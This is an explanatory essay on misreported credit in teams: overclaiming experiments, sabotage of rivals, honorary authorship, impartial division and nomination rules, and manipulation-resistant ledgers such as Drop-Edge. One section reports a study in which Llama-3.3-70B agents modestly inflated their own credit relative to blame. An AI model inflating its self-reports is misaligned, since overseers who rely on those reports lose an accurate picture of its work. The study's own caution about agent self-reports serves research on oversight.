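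Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023), in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, found larger errors among people who earned more for accurate answers. Groups of three discussed a riddle in an online chat, and each member then divided 100% of the credit among the three. Outside raters read the chat and did the same, and participants earned more the closer their answers were to the raters' average. On average, participants gave themselves 51% and the raters gave them 33%. Participants overclaimed even though their shares had to add up to 100% and they had the chat transcript in front of them. The results changed little when other participants answered three days later, so fading memory can't be the main cause. People seem to give their own contributions more weight even when they can see everybody's.

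The raters saw only what people typed, so they may have missed hard thinking that participants did beforehand. Lepper and colleagues also ran a version in which the groups added up numbers and a member's contribution was their share of the correct answers. The average claim was still above 40%, when a third would have been accurate.

### What reduces the bias, and what that means for reward rules

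Simple prompts can reduce overclaiming. In the MBA study, students overclaimed less if they estimated their teammates' shares, or merely listed their teammates' names, before estimating their own share. The result for names matters because estimating everybody's share might only remind people that the numbers should add up to 100, whereas a list of names contains no numbers. Schroeder also cites experiments in which people overclaimed less after thinking of their collaborators as individuals instead of as "the rest of the group".

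Talking to teammates helps too. In the adding task, 43% of participants claimed too high a rank within the group when they knew their teammates would see the claims but couldn't discuss them. When they could chat first, only 24% did. Those who reached agreement in the chat overclaimed by 5 points on average and the rest by 11, although easygoing groups may have been better at both agreeing and judging. Lepper and colleagues also recommend asking who contributed most and least instead of for percentages. In the riddle task, 70% of participants claimed a larger share than the raters gave them, but only 36% claimed a higher rank.

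None of these measures eliminated overclaiming. By Schroeder's figures, journal authors who took their co-authors into account still claimed roughly twice the available credit. A prompt is also unlikely to stop someone who has decided to claim 100%.

Most of the theory of truthful mechanisms assumes that each agent knows the truth about itself and misreports only when it benefits from doing so. A dominant-strategy truthful rule gives such an agent no reason to lie, but it doesn't correct an agent who is mistaken. Incentives can deal with lying, while better questions, shared records and conversation can reduce error. The distinction also affects what a designer can infer from an inaccurate report. In the puzzle experiment, fining every claim above the truth would have punished many people who were trying to be accurate, and a liar who added only five points would have looked much like everyone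 else.

Witnesses also make honest errors. If A and C both overlook part of what B did, their reports will agree but undervalue B's contribution.

### Marking down a rival

People also misreport their rivals' work on purpose. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had participants stuff envelopes and address them by hand. In some sessions participants counted their rivals' envelopes and graded the quality of the addresses, and these reports affected the rivals' pay. Participants undermined one another more when competing for a prize, which honest miscounting wouldn't explain.

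Participants often undercounted one another's envelopes, but only by a little, and preferred to give low marks for quality. This may be because anyone with the pile of envelopes can check a count, while a low mark for handwriting is a matter of opinion. Carpenter and colleagues also noted that sabotage seemed to burden the saboteur psychologically even when it cost no money, and a harsh opinion may be easier to live with than a false number. Besides making pay unfair, sabotage reduced effort. Participants who expected it worked less, so the prize raised effort only when participants couldn't judge one another.

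Olckers and Walsh cite further evidence in their survey. Huang and colleagues studied 432 employees and found that people gave coworkers lower grades when competing with them for promotion. In an experiment by Balietti and colleagues, participants made pictures and reviewed each other's work. Some had to split the prize with others whose work was accepted, and they too sabotaged their rivals to improve their own chances. The promotion study is especially relevant to credit claims because it involved real careers and coworkers who presumably knew one another's work.

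Yet most people lie far less than would serve them best. Dufwenberg and colleagues had 140 participants compete in groups of five for 500 Swedish kronor (about 50 dollars) by thinking of unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each participant then scored all five answer sheets, including their own, from 0 to 10, and the highest total won. The best strategy for winning was to give oneself 10 and everyone else 0, but only eight people did this. On average, participants gave themselves 7.14 and others 4.32. Some of that difference is probably honest overrating, since no group of participants earned more for being accurate.

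If all five had lied to the limit, they would have tied and each would have had a 20% chance of winning. In fact the most creative participant in a group, according to an independent score, won 38% of the time and the least creative never won. Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this by a dislike of looking like a cheat. In their model everyone knows how good the entries are but sees only who won. A winner's utility is

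$$1 - \theta c,$$

where 1 is the value of the prize, $c$ is how much the others expect that the winner cheated, and $\theta$ is how much a player minds this. A loser gets 0. In one equilibrium each player sometimes reports honestly and sometimes tells a lie just big enough to reach a common winning total. A player will mix the two only if winning and losing are equally attractive, so $c$ must equal $1/\theta$. For a player who needs a lie of size $d$ and tells it with probability $p$, this means

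$$p \times d = \frac{1}{\theta}.$$

If $1/\theta$ is 2, a strong player who needs 4 extra points lies half the time, and a weak player who needs 10 extra points lies a fifth of the time. The weak player therefore wins less often, even though both sometimes lie.

The model predicts more cheating where quality is harder to judge, because a winner can then pass off a lie as an honest difference of opinion. Dufwenberg and colleagues tried to test a related prediction by telling half the participants that everyone would later see an independent ranking. Two participants in that half lied as much as they could, compared with six in the other half, but the experiment was too small to show whether the announcement helped the best candidate win.

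### Friends and traded favors

A false report can also give others credit they haven't earned. Authors who appear together on a scientific paper vouch for one another, and *honorary authors* are those who didn't contribute enough to be listed. An opinion piece, *Don't fall in common science pitfall!*, lists reasons for adding them, including the prestige of a well-known name, a wish to placate a competitor and the hope of future collaboration. In that last case, the favor is returned later, perhaps on a different paper, so the record of a single project won't reveal the trade. Similarly, Olckers and Walsh mention entrepreneurs who favored friends and family when reporting on competitors for loans. An agent that can create sybils, or false extra identities, can use them to vouch for itself without help from friends.

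Such reports meet little opposition because the loss is spread among many people. When three helpers share 12 units and A and B inflate each other's part, C notices the loss. But an extra name on a list of authors takes only a little credit from each of the others, and objecting may end a friendship. A long list isn't proof of unearned credit, but *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* cites a survey in which authors in fourth place or later usually contributed less than 10%, a level at which several guidelines suggest an acknowledgment instead.

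Estimates of how common this is again depend on the report form. *Author contributions to ecological publications* describes a survey of authors in the *Croatian Medical Journal* that used different disclosure forms. The share of authors classified as honorary was 63% with a form that asked about categories of contribution, 55% with an open-ended form, and only 19% with a checklist that showed which contributions qualify for authorship. The checklist may have reminded people of work they had done, but it also showed them which boxes to tick to qualify, so the lower figure isn't evidence that they were more honest.

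### Self-credit in language-model agents

Language-model agents show a similar bias in a weaker form. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, with 764 people who had done the same task. Participants worked in pairs, looking for food in places where larger rewards came with a greater risk of attack by a predator. Each partner chose a location, the pair went to the midpoint between their choices, and they shared the reward or loss equally. Each partner then rated its own responsibility from 0 (entirely the partner's) to 1 (entirely its own), as credit after a success and as blame after an attack.

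On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame, while the agents claimed 0.031 more. The agents gave the exact midpoint in 74% of their answers and never claimed all the credit. Among people, the bias came mainly from the more cautious partner, who claimed 0.469 of the credit for successes but accepted only 0.300 of the blame for failures. Among agents, it came from the bolder partner, who claimed 0.656 of the credit and accepted 0.568 of the blame, while the cautious partner's ratings were almost equal in both cases. When the two agents had chosen different locations, their average ratings added up to about 109% of the credit and 100% of the blame.

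This doesn't look like the spouses' bias, since the spouses also claimed too much of the blame. And each agent made only one choice per round, so it had little of its partner's work to overlook.

The ratings had no effect on anyone's reward, so the experiment measures how this model divides credit when it has nothing to gain by exaggerating. Okada and colleagues tested only one 2024 model and gave the agents artificial personalities so that their attitudes to risk would differ. They also caution against relying on such self-reports to oversee agents. People with a larger bias tended to give less weight to their partner's wishes when choosing a location. Among the agents, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were, so an agent's modest claim of credit was little evidence of how considerately it had behaved.

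## Dividing a reward by what each agent says of the others

A designer who can't trust what B says about itself can still ask B about A and C. Competitors often underrate one another, so B's answer is useful only if B can't profit from it. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) gives a way to divide a sum of money that meets this condition. Each helper reports only how the others' shares should compare, for example that A deserves three times as much as C.

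A rule for combining such reports is *impartial* if a helper's report can't change that helper's share. It is *consensual* if it chooses the division that agrees with every report whenever such a division exists. It is *exact*, or budget-balanced, if the shares always add up to the whole reward.

An impartial rule is dominant-strategy truthful for helpers who care only about their own share, because no lie can raise it. An equal split is impartial and exact, but it doesn't depend on the reports. A consensus requirement makes the shares depend on them. It applies only when the reports fit together perfectly, but with three helpers, consensus and impartiality together determine every share.

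The definition of contribution still matters because the reports are ratios. In the case of the three copies, every leave-one-out contribution is 0, so the ratio between any two is undefined. With Shapley values, each helper could honestly report that the other two contributed equally.

### Three helpers

Write $r^k_{ij}$ for the ratio of $i$'s deserved share to $j$'s, as helper $k$ reports it. Out of a reward of 1, helper 1 gets

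$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2_{31} + r^3_{21}}.$$

The denominator counts helper 1 as one unit and adds the sizes of the other two relative to helper 1. Helper 2 supplies one of these sizes and helper 3 supplies the other. The formulas for helpers 2 and 3 follow the same pattern.

In the running example the contributions are 6, 4 and 2 and the reward is 12. An honest B reports that C deserves a third as much as A, and an honest C reports that B deserves two thirds as much as A. A therefore gets $12/(1 + 1/3 + 2/3) = 6$, and the same calculation gives B 4 and C 2. Now let B change its report while A and C stay honest:

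| B's report | A | B | C | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C deserves a third as much as A (true) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C deserves as much as A | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C deserves half as much again as A | 3.79 | 4 | 3.27 | 0.94 |

B can hurt A and help C, but B's own credit stays at 4.

De Clippel and colleagues proved that this is the only impartial and consensual rule for three helpers. Suppose B says that C deserves as much as A, and C says that B deserves two thirds as much as A. If A reported that B deserves two thirds as much as C, all three reports would fit a division of 4.5 for A, 3 for B and 4.5 for C, so a consensual rule would give A 4.5. Under an impartial rule, A's report can't affect A's share, so A must get 4.5 whatever it reports. The same argument determines the shares of B and C.

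The trouble is that each share comes from a different imaginary agreement. After B's lie, A's 4.5 comes from the division 4.5, 3, 4.5, B's 4 comes from 6, 4, 2, and C's 3 comes from 3, 6, 3. Nothing makes these three numbers add up to 12. To see that they always fall short, let $a$ be B's report of C's share relative to A's, $b$ be C's report of B's share relative to A's, and $c$ be A's report of C's share relative to B's. The reports are consistent when $k = bc/a$ equals 1. The shares of A, B and C are then

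$$\frac{1}{1+a+b}, \qquad \frac{b}{1+b+ka}, \qquad \frac{a}{1+a+b/k}.$$

At $k = 1$ they add up to 1. If we hold $a$ and $b$ fixed and vary $k$, the derivative of the sum is

$$ab\left[\frac{1}{(k+ka+b)^2} - \frac{1}{(1+ka+b)^2}\right],$$

which is positive below $k = 1$ and negative above it. Any inconsistency therefore leaves money unpaid. As no other rule is both impartial and consensual, no three-helper rule can have all three properties.

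The loss can be large. Suppose A says that B deserves ten times as much as C, B says that C deserves ten times as much as A, and C says that A deserves ten times as much as B. Each of them gets 1.08, and nearly three quarters of the reward is not handed out.

Goldman and Procaccia (2014), in *Spliddit*, an account of a website they built for fair division, point out that scaling the shares up until they total 12 destroys impartiality, because a helper can change the total and so its own scaled share. In the example, B's first lie would raise its credit from 4 to 4.17. If B dismissed A's part as negligible beside C's, its credit would approach 6. The unpaid money has to go to somebody outside the group or back to the designer.

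### Four or more helpers

With a fourth helper, an exact rule becomes possible. De Clippel and colleagues split the reward into as many equal parts as there are helpers and make each helper the *residual agent* for one part. To divide a part, they proceed as follows:

1. They discard the residual agent's report.
2. They calculate every other helper's share of the part, using a formula like the one for three helpers. Where several people have reported on the same pair, they take an average of the ratios.
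3. They give the residual agent whatever remains.

The shares of each part add up exactly, because one agent, the residual agent, always takes the remainder. It can't increase that remainder by making the others' shares smaller, because the rule has discarded its report. In the other parts, a helper's share depends only on how others compare it with its peers. So no helper can affect its own total. If all the reports agree, the remainder is what the residual agent deserves, and the rule is consensual too. The method fails with three helpers because, once the rule has discarded one report, nobody is left to compare the other two.

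Suppose D joins the group and contributes 4. The contributions are now 6, 4, 2 and 4, the reward is 16, and each part is worth 4. B falsely reports that A contributed only as much as C, but reports the ratio between C and D honestly. The table shows the result when the rule uses ordinary averages.

| Residual agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.29 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| B | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
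| C | 0.92 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| D | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Total | 4.71 | 4 | 2.48 | 4.81 |

Where B is the residual agent, the rule ignores B's report, the only false one, so everyone gets the correct amount. In the other parts, A loses and C and D gain. B gets 1 from each part, the same as if it had told the truth, and the designer pays out all 16.

The designer can use an ordinary mean, a geometric mean, or a median, provided the median is the higher of the two middle values when the number of reports is even. The harmonic mean doesn't work, because the other helpers' shares could then add up to more than the whole reward and leave the residual agent owing money. De Clippel and colleagues also showed that if the reports nearly agree on a division, the outcome is correspondingly close to it. This matters in practice because people remember events slightly differently.

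Spliddit, which opened to the public in November 2014, used this rule with ordinary averages. Its suggested uses included company bonuses, class projects and credit for scientific papers. The site accepted only groups of four or more, so that it could always hand out 100% of the credit.

### Simpler rules for students and lawyers

Teachers often use a method that is easier to explain, which Duzhin (2019) describes in *Learning in teams*. Each student divides an imaginary pie among their teammates, and a student's credit is the average of the slices they receive. The method is impartial and exact, so it can't also be consensual in a team of three. If A, B and C honestly divide their pies according to contributions of 6, 4 and 2, they receive 5.4, 4.27 and 2.33 out of 12. A receives less than 6 because A has to give away a whole pie. Even a student who did all the work in a team of three would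 get only two thirds of the credit.

Duzhin wanted a method that gives the right answer when everybody is honest. His version compares students in pairs, using the reports of the others, and turns the ratios into shares that add up to 1. But a student can gain by lying. In his example, the true shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the third student raises their share from 0.25 to about 0.26 by claiming that the other two contributed equally. Duzhin guessed that no accurate method could be completely safe from such lies. The 2008 theorems had already shown that this is true for teams of three but not for larger teams.

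The stakes are higher when law firms divide their fees. When courts in the United States combine thousands of similar lawsuits, many firms work on them together, and a judge may award one sum to all the plaintiffs' lawyers. *Distributing Attorney Fees in Multidistrict Litigation* (Cheng, Edelman and Fitzpatrick, 2021) describes the case over concussions in the National Football League, in which the judge awarded more than $100 million to 26 firms. The firms then spent two more years litigating the division. The paper proposes that each firm assess the others' relative contributions, and that the court use statistical or optimization methods to find a consensus or a compromise. A judge could impose the result or use it to start mediation. The proposal suits the problem well because the firms know far more than the judge about who did the work. But the firms also meet again in later cases,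 where they can return favors.

### When only one can win

A rule that stops agents from raising their own shares by lying can still let them raise their rank. In the last row of the three-helper table, B's lie leaves its own share at 4 but lowers A's to 3.79. If the three were writing a paper and listed themselves in order of credit, the lie would move B from second place to first. Goldman and Procaccia acknowledge this problem but still think it reasonable to use Spliddit for ordering authors.

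The same problem arises when there is a single indivisible prize. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied groups in which everyone nominates one other member. They call a rule impartial if a member's nomination never affects whether that member wins. Giving the prize to whoever has the most nominations isn't impartial, because a member may win by not nominating a close rival. Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule can meet both of two requirements that seem modest: a member whom all the others nominate must win, and a member whom nobody nominates must not.

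Their general proof is difficult, but with three helpers the first requirement alone is enough to contradict impartiality. Suppose A nominates B, B nominates C and C nominates A. Someone has to win, say A. If A had nominated C instead, both A and B would have nominated C, so C would have had to win. A would then have lost the prize by changing its own nomination, which impartiality forbids. The same argument works if B or C wins.

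In larger groups, a rule can meet either requirement without the other. One rule names a default winner in advance, ignores that person's vote, and gives the prize to anyone else who has a majority of the remaining votes. Everybody's favorite then wins, but a default winner with no votes may also win. Another rule lets one member choose the default winner. The winner always has at least one vote, but the member who chooses can never win.

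Holzman and Moulin's own proposal spreads power more evenly. It divides the group into districts of at least three members, and anyone whom a majority of their district nominates becomes a local winner. Everyone who isn't a local winner then decides among the local winners, using the same nominations. If no district has a local winner, the prize goes to a default member, who may be someone nobody nominated.

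Impartial rules can do better when they don't have to pick exactly one winner with certainty. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) allows more than one winner. Under its rule, *plurality with runners-up*, a member who is one vote behind a sole leader, and who voted for that leader, also wins. That member could have forced a tie by voting for someone else, so the rule removes the reason to do it. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm) instead uses an impartial lottery whose winner has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most popular member. No impartial rule can guarantee more.

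Many organizations avoid the conflict by appointing a jury whose members can't win. *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2025) proves that, among methods that give members no reason to lie, juries are best only in very small groups, of at most three when someone must get the prize. In larger groups, juries do worse because they ignore what the candidates know about one another. The paper's practical alternative ranks all members by what the others report and draws one at random from those above a threshold. The drawn member wins only if no report of its own could have put it below the threshold, and otherwise nobody wins. This performs almost as well as the best possible rule when no single member's knowledge is crucial for judging many of the others. Dividing money is easier because the designer can give everybody a part instead of letting one comparison decide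 the whole reward.

### Why tell the truth if nothing depends on it?

Impartiality removes the reason to lie but doesn't give agents a reason to be honest. B gets 4 whatever it reports. Carvalho and Larson (2010), in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, call this the main drawback of a scheme in which agents divide points among their peers. Every set of reports is a game-theoretic equilibrium, so we can't predict from theory alone that the reports will be true.

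Experiments suggest that people do better than this. Gantner and Kerschbamer (2016), in *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, tested the three-helper rule with more than 600 participants. Each participant earned 2, 3 or 4 points according to their rank in a general-knowledge quiz, and then joined two others who had competed in different sets. The group's money depended on all three scores, so that a group with 2, 3 and 4 points, for example, had 36 units to divide. Participants favored themselves when asked what would be fair, with nothing at stake. In such a group, those with 4 points thought they should get 16.36 units on average, while their partners thought they should get 14.30.

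Under the impartial rule, participants reported only on their two partners, and the bias disappeared. The median report matched the ratio of the partners' points in every role, although participants with the fewest points tended to understate the gap between their partners. The reports agreed so closely that very little money went unpaid.

| What each member reports | How the rule pays | Share of the money paid out |
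|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the other two | Impartial rule | 98–99% |
| Own share | The claim, minus a fine on everybody if the claims exceed the total | 71–80% |
| A full division | Own claims, starting with the least greedy | 97–98% |
| A full division | Average of all three reports | 100% |

The averaging rule paid out the full sum but rewarded greedy claims. In groups with 24 units, members with 2 points claimed 14.21 units for themselves on average, while their partners gave them 4.24. Only about a quarter of participants claimed the whole sum, so those who tried to propose a fair division lost out to those who didn't. Participants judged the impartial rule's outcomes fairer than the averaging rule's. Some had rated the impartial rule lower before they saw what it paid, perhaps because it didn't let them claim a share for themselves.

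Reports that can't benefit the reporter can also make people work harder. The idea comes from a bonus scheme at the National City Bank in the 1920s, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described in *The Great Crash 1929*. Each officer signed a ballot saying how much of the bonus pool every other officer should get, and the average guided the payments. Dong, Falvey and Luckraz (2019), in *Fair share and social efficiency*, tested a version of this scheme in the laboratory. Players decide how much of their money to put into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor $\beta$. The players see what everybody put in, and their reports on one another determine how the pool is divided.

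With three players and equal shares, a player gets back $\beta/3$ for each unit contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing unless $\beta$ is at least 3. Under the peer rule, each player divides a third of the pool between the other two. If everyone rewards contributions proportionally and the others have contributed all their money, a player's last unit returns $5\beta/6$, so contributing everything is an equilibrium once $\beta$ reaches 1.2. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium up to $\beta = 1.5$, so the rule doesn't guarantee that players will contribute.

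The players mostly rewarded one another in proportion to their contributions. In *On a mechanism that improves efficiency and reduces inequality* (Falvey, Lane and Luckraz, 2022), average contributions were 80% of what players had and reached 92% in the last round, when 83% of players contributed everything. In typical experiments with equal sharing, contributions start at 40–60% and decline to 15–25%. The peer rule is the same as the students' pie method, which gives strong contributors slightly too little, so credit evidently doesn't have to be exactly right to encourage effort.

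Falvey and colleagues then gave the players unequal amounts, such as 12, 8 and 4. The peer rule again raised contributions, but the players' idea of fairness depended on their own position. When they were rich, they gave more weight to the amount that others contributed, and when they were poor, to the proportion of their money that others gave up. No one could gain by favoring either measure, so removing the incentive for bias doesn't guarantee impartial judgments.

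These results answer the objection for people in a laboratory, where everyone could see the others' points or contributions on a screen and the sums were small. At 25 cents a unit, the largest pot in Gantner and Kerschbamer's study was worth 15 euros. The results are much weaker evidence about helpers who must reconstruct months of work from memory, or about a software agent designed only to maximize its own credit. Such an agent has no more reason to tell the truth than to answer at random. A small payment for accurate reports, as in peer prediction, would give it a reason to tell the truth, but the payment would have to leave the division impartial.

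### Favors between helpers

A small bribe can also persuade an indifferent helper to lie. In the four-helper example, B's lie about A raised D's credit by 0.81 without reducing B's own. D could give B half of that gain, and both would be better off.

Agents can collude without money. Suppose B and D each double the other's contribution in their reports and are otherwise honest. B's credit and D's credit both rise from 4 to 4.69, while A's falls from 6 to 4.96 and C's from 2 to 1.66. Neither B's nor D's report affected its own share, so the rule is working as designed. Impartiality protects against helpers who act alone and care only about themselves. Olckers and Walsh note in their survey that most models of peer judgment assume that agents behave this way, even though favoritism is common in practice.

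In Duzhin's experience, when students grade teammates on a simple absolute scale, nearly all give one another top marks to avoid hurting a friend. Asking for ratios or shares of a pie at least prevents everyone from receiving the maximum. Duzhin also asks students to justify their numbers in writing, and the instructor gives more weight to credible reports. He admits that two friends who write convincingly can still deceive the instructor.

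In larger groups, a designer can take medians instead of means. With seven helpers, the other five can compare any pair. If the other reports all agree, a single friend's inflated report doesn't move the median, so B and D would gain nothing by doubling each other's contributions. A larger clique could still succeed, and a group of four has too few reports for the median to help.

Carvalho and Larson proposed a stronger defense, which pays helpers partly for predicting how the group will grade each peer. A helper who inflates a friend's grade then loses money on a bad prediction. But making every bribe unprofitable requires very large payments for predictions, which is a serious drawback for a designer who wants to reward contributions. With four helpers, less than a quarter of the highest possible reward would depend on the helper's own grade, and the rest would depend on predicting well.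 The designer would also have to keep part of the reward in most cases.

### Work that the peers did not see

If only B knows that it spent an evening testing the result, a rule that excludes agents' reports about themselves can't credit that work. De Clippel and colleagues defend the exclusion with the old saying that nobody is a good judge in their own cause.

One answer is to let B make its case to A and C before they report. B can show them a log of the tests, and they can adjust their ratios if they believe it. The three-helper rule encourages such conversations because it gives out the full reward only if the reports are consistent. But consistent reports earn the full reward even when they are false, so a persuasive B could talk them into giving it too much credit.

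Leaving out self-assessments can also distort grades, as Olckers and Walsh explain. Say A is a generous grader who gives itself 9 and B 8, while B is strict and gives A 6 and itself 5. Both think A did slightly better. Without the self-assessments, A gets 6 and B gets 8, so B ranks higher. Ratios reported by third parties avoid this, since a helper who is equally generous to two peers doesn't change the ratio between them.

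The peers may not have seen one another's work either. De Clippel and colleagues say that their exact rules still apply if, for every pair of helpers, at least two others can compare them. The rules then average the available reports. A team that worked in one room could easily meet this condition, but it would rule out a long chain of helpers who each dealt only with the next.

In *Friend-Based Ranking*, Bloch and Olckers (2020) studied how much a planner can learn when people know only their friends. The planner wants to rank everyone, perhaps by need or ability, and can't make payments. Each person can say who ranks higher between two friends, or between themselves and a friend. The planner wants honesty to be each person's best choice if the others are honest, whatever the true ranking. Bloch and Olckers proved that the planner can achieve this without losing any of the group's information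 if and only if every two friends have another friend in common.

The planner can use an agent's comparison of itself with another only when a third agent can back it. If only A and B know which of them did more, each wants to name itself, and the planner can't choose between them. If C knows them both, the planner has three reports on the pair, and two honest reports outweigh a lone lie by A or B. The planner must also make sure that C can't improve its own place by lying about A and B, which makes the full method complicated.

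To get a complete ranking, the planner needs a stronger condition, that every two people have a friend in common, whether or not they know each other. The network that satisfies this with the fewest links looks like a windmill, with one person at the center who knows everyone and the others mostly in pairs. A team with a coordinator could have this shape, but the ranking would then depend heavily on what the coordinator says.

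Real communities rarely meet these conditions. Bloch and Olckers examined 633 Indonesian hamlets, of which 127 satisfied the weaker condition and 45 the stronger one. None of the larger villages they examined in Karnataka, India, satisfied either. Where the conditions fail, a planner can divide people into two groups and have each group rank the other. Nobody can then affect their own rank, so nobody gains by lying, whatever the others do, but the planner doesn't learn how members of one group compare with members of the other.

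## Credit computed without the claimant's own report

Impartial division relies on opinions about what other people deserve, while file-sharing networks and advertising platforms rely on reports of fact, such as who uploaded a file to whom or when a user clicked on an ad. The agents who make these reports usually gain from them, and often no one else observed the event. In both settings, researchers have proposed computing an agent's credit without that agent's own report.

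### A ledger of help

Users of a file-sharing network send one another pieces of films, music or software. BitTorrent, the best-known system, makes them trade pieces immediately, so a user has little reason to keep uploading once a download ends. Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010), in *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, cite a measurement in which more than 80% of users went offline as soon as their download finished. A ledger would let users help now and receive help later from someone else, but it is hard to keep one when no outsider can observe who helped whom.

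Their model describes all the help in a *work graph*. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from agent $i$ to agent $j$ has a weight $w(i,j)$, the number of units of work that $i$ has done for $j$. An agent's net contribution is the work it has done minus the work it has received:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \bigl[w(i,j) - w(j,i)\bigr].$$

In a ledger, a report that $i$ helped $j$ credits $i$ and debits $j$ by the same amount. An agent that acknowledges help therefore takes on a debt, whereas under an impartial rule, praising a teammate does not reduce the speaker's own credit.

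Each agent sees only its own dealings in the graph and hears reports about the rest, so it may hold two conflicting figures for the work between two other agents. From time to time, several candidates ask an agent $i$ for help at once. Agent $i$ then estimates each candidate's net contribution as a score and does a unit of work for the candidate with the highest score, so credit in this system means priority in receiving help.

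### How BarterCast rewards false claims

BarterCast is a ledger for Tribler, a file-sharing program from Delft University of Technology. Under its rules, $i$ trusts its own records above anybody's reports. For work between two other agents, it takes the larger of the two figures they report and counts a missing report as 0. There is an innocent reason for this: reports take time to spread, and the larger figure is normally the more recent one. Agent $j$'s score is then

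$$MF(j,i) - MF(i,j).$$

Here $MF(j,i)$, the *maximum flow*, is the most work that $i$ can trace from $j$ to $i$, directly or through other agents, when no arrow can carry more than its weight. If $j$ did 50 units for $k$, and $k$ did 10 for $i$, that route carries 10. A false claim about $k$ therefore can't bring $j$ more credit than the amount of work $k$ has done for $i$.

The limit gives little protection when $j$ can make many claims. Suppose three agents have each done 10 units of work for $i$, and $j$ has done nothing for anyone. $j$ then reports that it did 10 units for each of the three, whom it has never met. They have filed no reports about $j$, so in each case $i$ compares 10 with 0 and takes the 10. Each claim opens a route of 10 units from $j$ to $i$, and $j$'s score rises from 0 to 30.

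An honest report from another agent may not stop a false claim from being credited. Suppose $i$ and $j$ have each done 5 units of work for the other, $i$ and $k$ have done the same, and $j$ and $k have each done 2 for the other. Agents $j$ and $k$ then both score 0. If $j$ now claims to have done 5 units for $k$ instead of 2, $i$ also has $k$'s honest figure but uses the larger one. Agent $j$'s score rises to 3 and $k$'s falls to −3. Whatever the others do, $j$'s best strategy is to report unlimited work done and none received.

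### Leaving out the candidates' reports

The alternative that Seuken and colleagues propose, *Drop-Edge*, keeps the maximum flow but changes which reports $i$ uses:

- For its own dealings, $i$ uses its own records.
- For work between a candidate and a non-candidate, it uses only the non-candidate's figure.
- For work between two candidates, it uses neither figure and sets the weight to 0.
- For work between two non-candidates, it takes the larger figure, as before.

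The claims about three strangers now fail because none of the three reports any work from $j$. The inflated claim about $k$ fails too. If $k$ is a rival candidate, $i$ ignores the work between $j$ and $k$. Otherwise, $i$ uses $k$'s honest figure.

While $j$ is a candidate, $i$ uses no report from $j$, so $j$ can't gain by lying and can't lower a rival's score. The impartial rule for three helpers doesn't prevent the latter, since under that rule B could push A's share below B's own.

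The price is lost information. Suppose a network has $n$ agents, of whom $m$ are candidates, picked at random. Take one candidate and any agent it has dealt with. The chance that this other agent is also a candidate is $(m-1)/(n-1)$, and in that case $i$ ignores their dealings. On average, $i$ therefore counts only

$$1 - \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

of a candidate's net contribution. With 5 candidates among 100 agents, the loss is about 4%. With 50 among 100,000, it is below 0.05%. In a small group the loss is severe. If helpers A, B and C all compete for the same 12 units, the rule discards everything they report about one another and leaves only what the beneficiary saw for itself.

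The formula also describes an average over many sets of candidates. A 4% loss for everyone wouldn't change the ranking, but in a particular round, a candidate that has worked mostly for its current rivals could lose nearly all its credit. Seuken and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't show whether $i$ picks the right candidate, so they used a simulation to test that.

The simulation ran 100 agents for 100 time steps. Cooperative agents did a unit of work at every step, and free-riders, who made up half the population, did one at every other step. Some of the free-riders also lied as much as BarterCast allowed. Each agent with work to give chose among five random candidates. It used the scores 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise, as BitTorrent programs sometimes do to give newcomers a chance.

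When 10% of all agents were liars and reports spread by word of mouth, each liar under BarterCast received three times as much service as the other agents. When a central server gave everybody every report at once, the liars received more than five times as much, presumably because their lies also spread faster. Their advantage grew in a longer run. Under Drop-Edge, cooperative agents received almost twice as much service as free-riders, which is about right because they did twice the work. In a population without liars, Drop-Edge served cooperative agents less than 5% worse than BarterCast did.

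The Drop-Edge figures assume that free-riders stop lying once lying gains them nothing. In other runs the free-riders lied anyway, and cooperative agents did slightly worse but still much better than under BarterCast. The simulation was also more favorable to Drop-Edge than some real networks would be, because candidates met at random. People with the same taste in films would compete with their own trading partners more often, and Drop-Edge would then discard more of their history.

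### The beneficiary as a witness

If $j$ says that it helped $k$, the obvious agent to ask is $k$, which knows whether the help arrived and claims no credit for itself by confirming it. Drop-Edge relies on $k$'s report whenever $j$ is a candidate and $k$ isn't. In a ledger, though, any help $k$ admits receiving counts as a debt, so $k$ has an incentive to understate it. An agent's best lie under BarterCast has two parts, and the part it tells as a beneficiary is that it received nothing.

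When $j$ and $k$ report different amounts for the work $j$ did for $k$, simple ways of settling the conflict still leave at least one of them a reason to lie. Suppose $j$ did 4 units. If $i$ takes the larger figure, $k$ can't erase the debt as long as $j$ reports it, but $j$ can claim 40. If $i$ takes the smaller figure, exaggeration fails, but $k$ can report 0 and erase both its own debt and $j$'s credit. If $i$ takes the average, both have a reason to lie.

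Drop-Edge avoids this choice because the set of candidates changes. While $k$ is asking for help, its reports don't count, so denying a debt can't improve its score. While $k$ isn't asking, its report affects $j$'s score but not $k$'s. It then has no reason to deny the help but, as with impartial division, no reason to acknowledge it either. If $k$ doesn't report, $j$ loses the credit.

A lie could still have indirect effects. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) extended the proof to lies that an agent tells before it becomes a candidate. The extension compares the scores with and without the lie, assuming the same later dealings. But Seuken and Parkes note that a report can change whom other agents help in the meantime, so the later dealings might differ.

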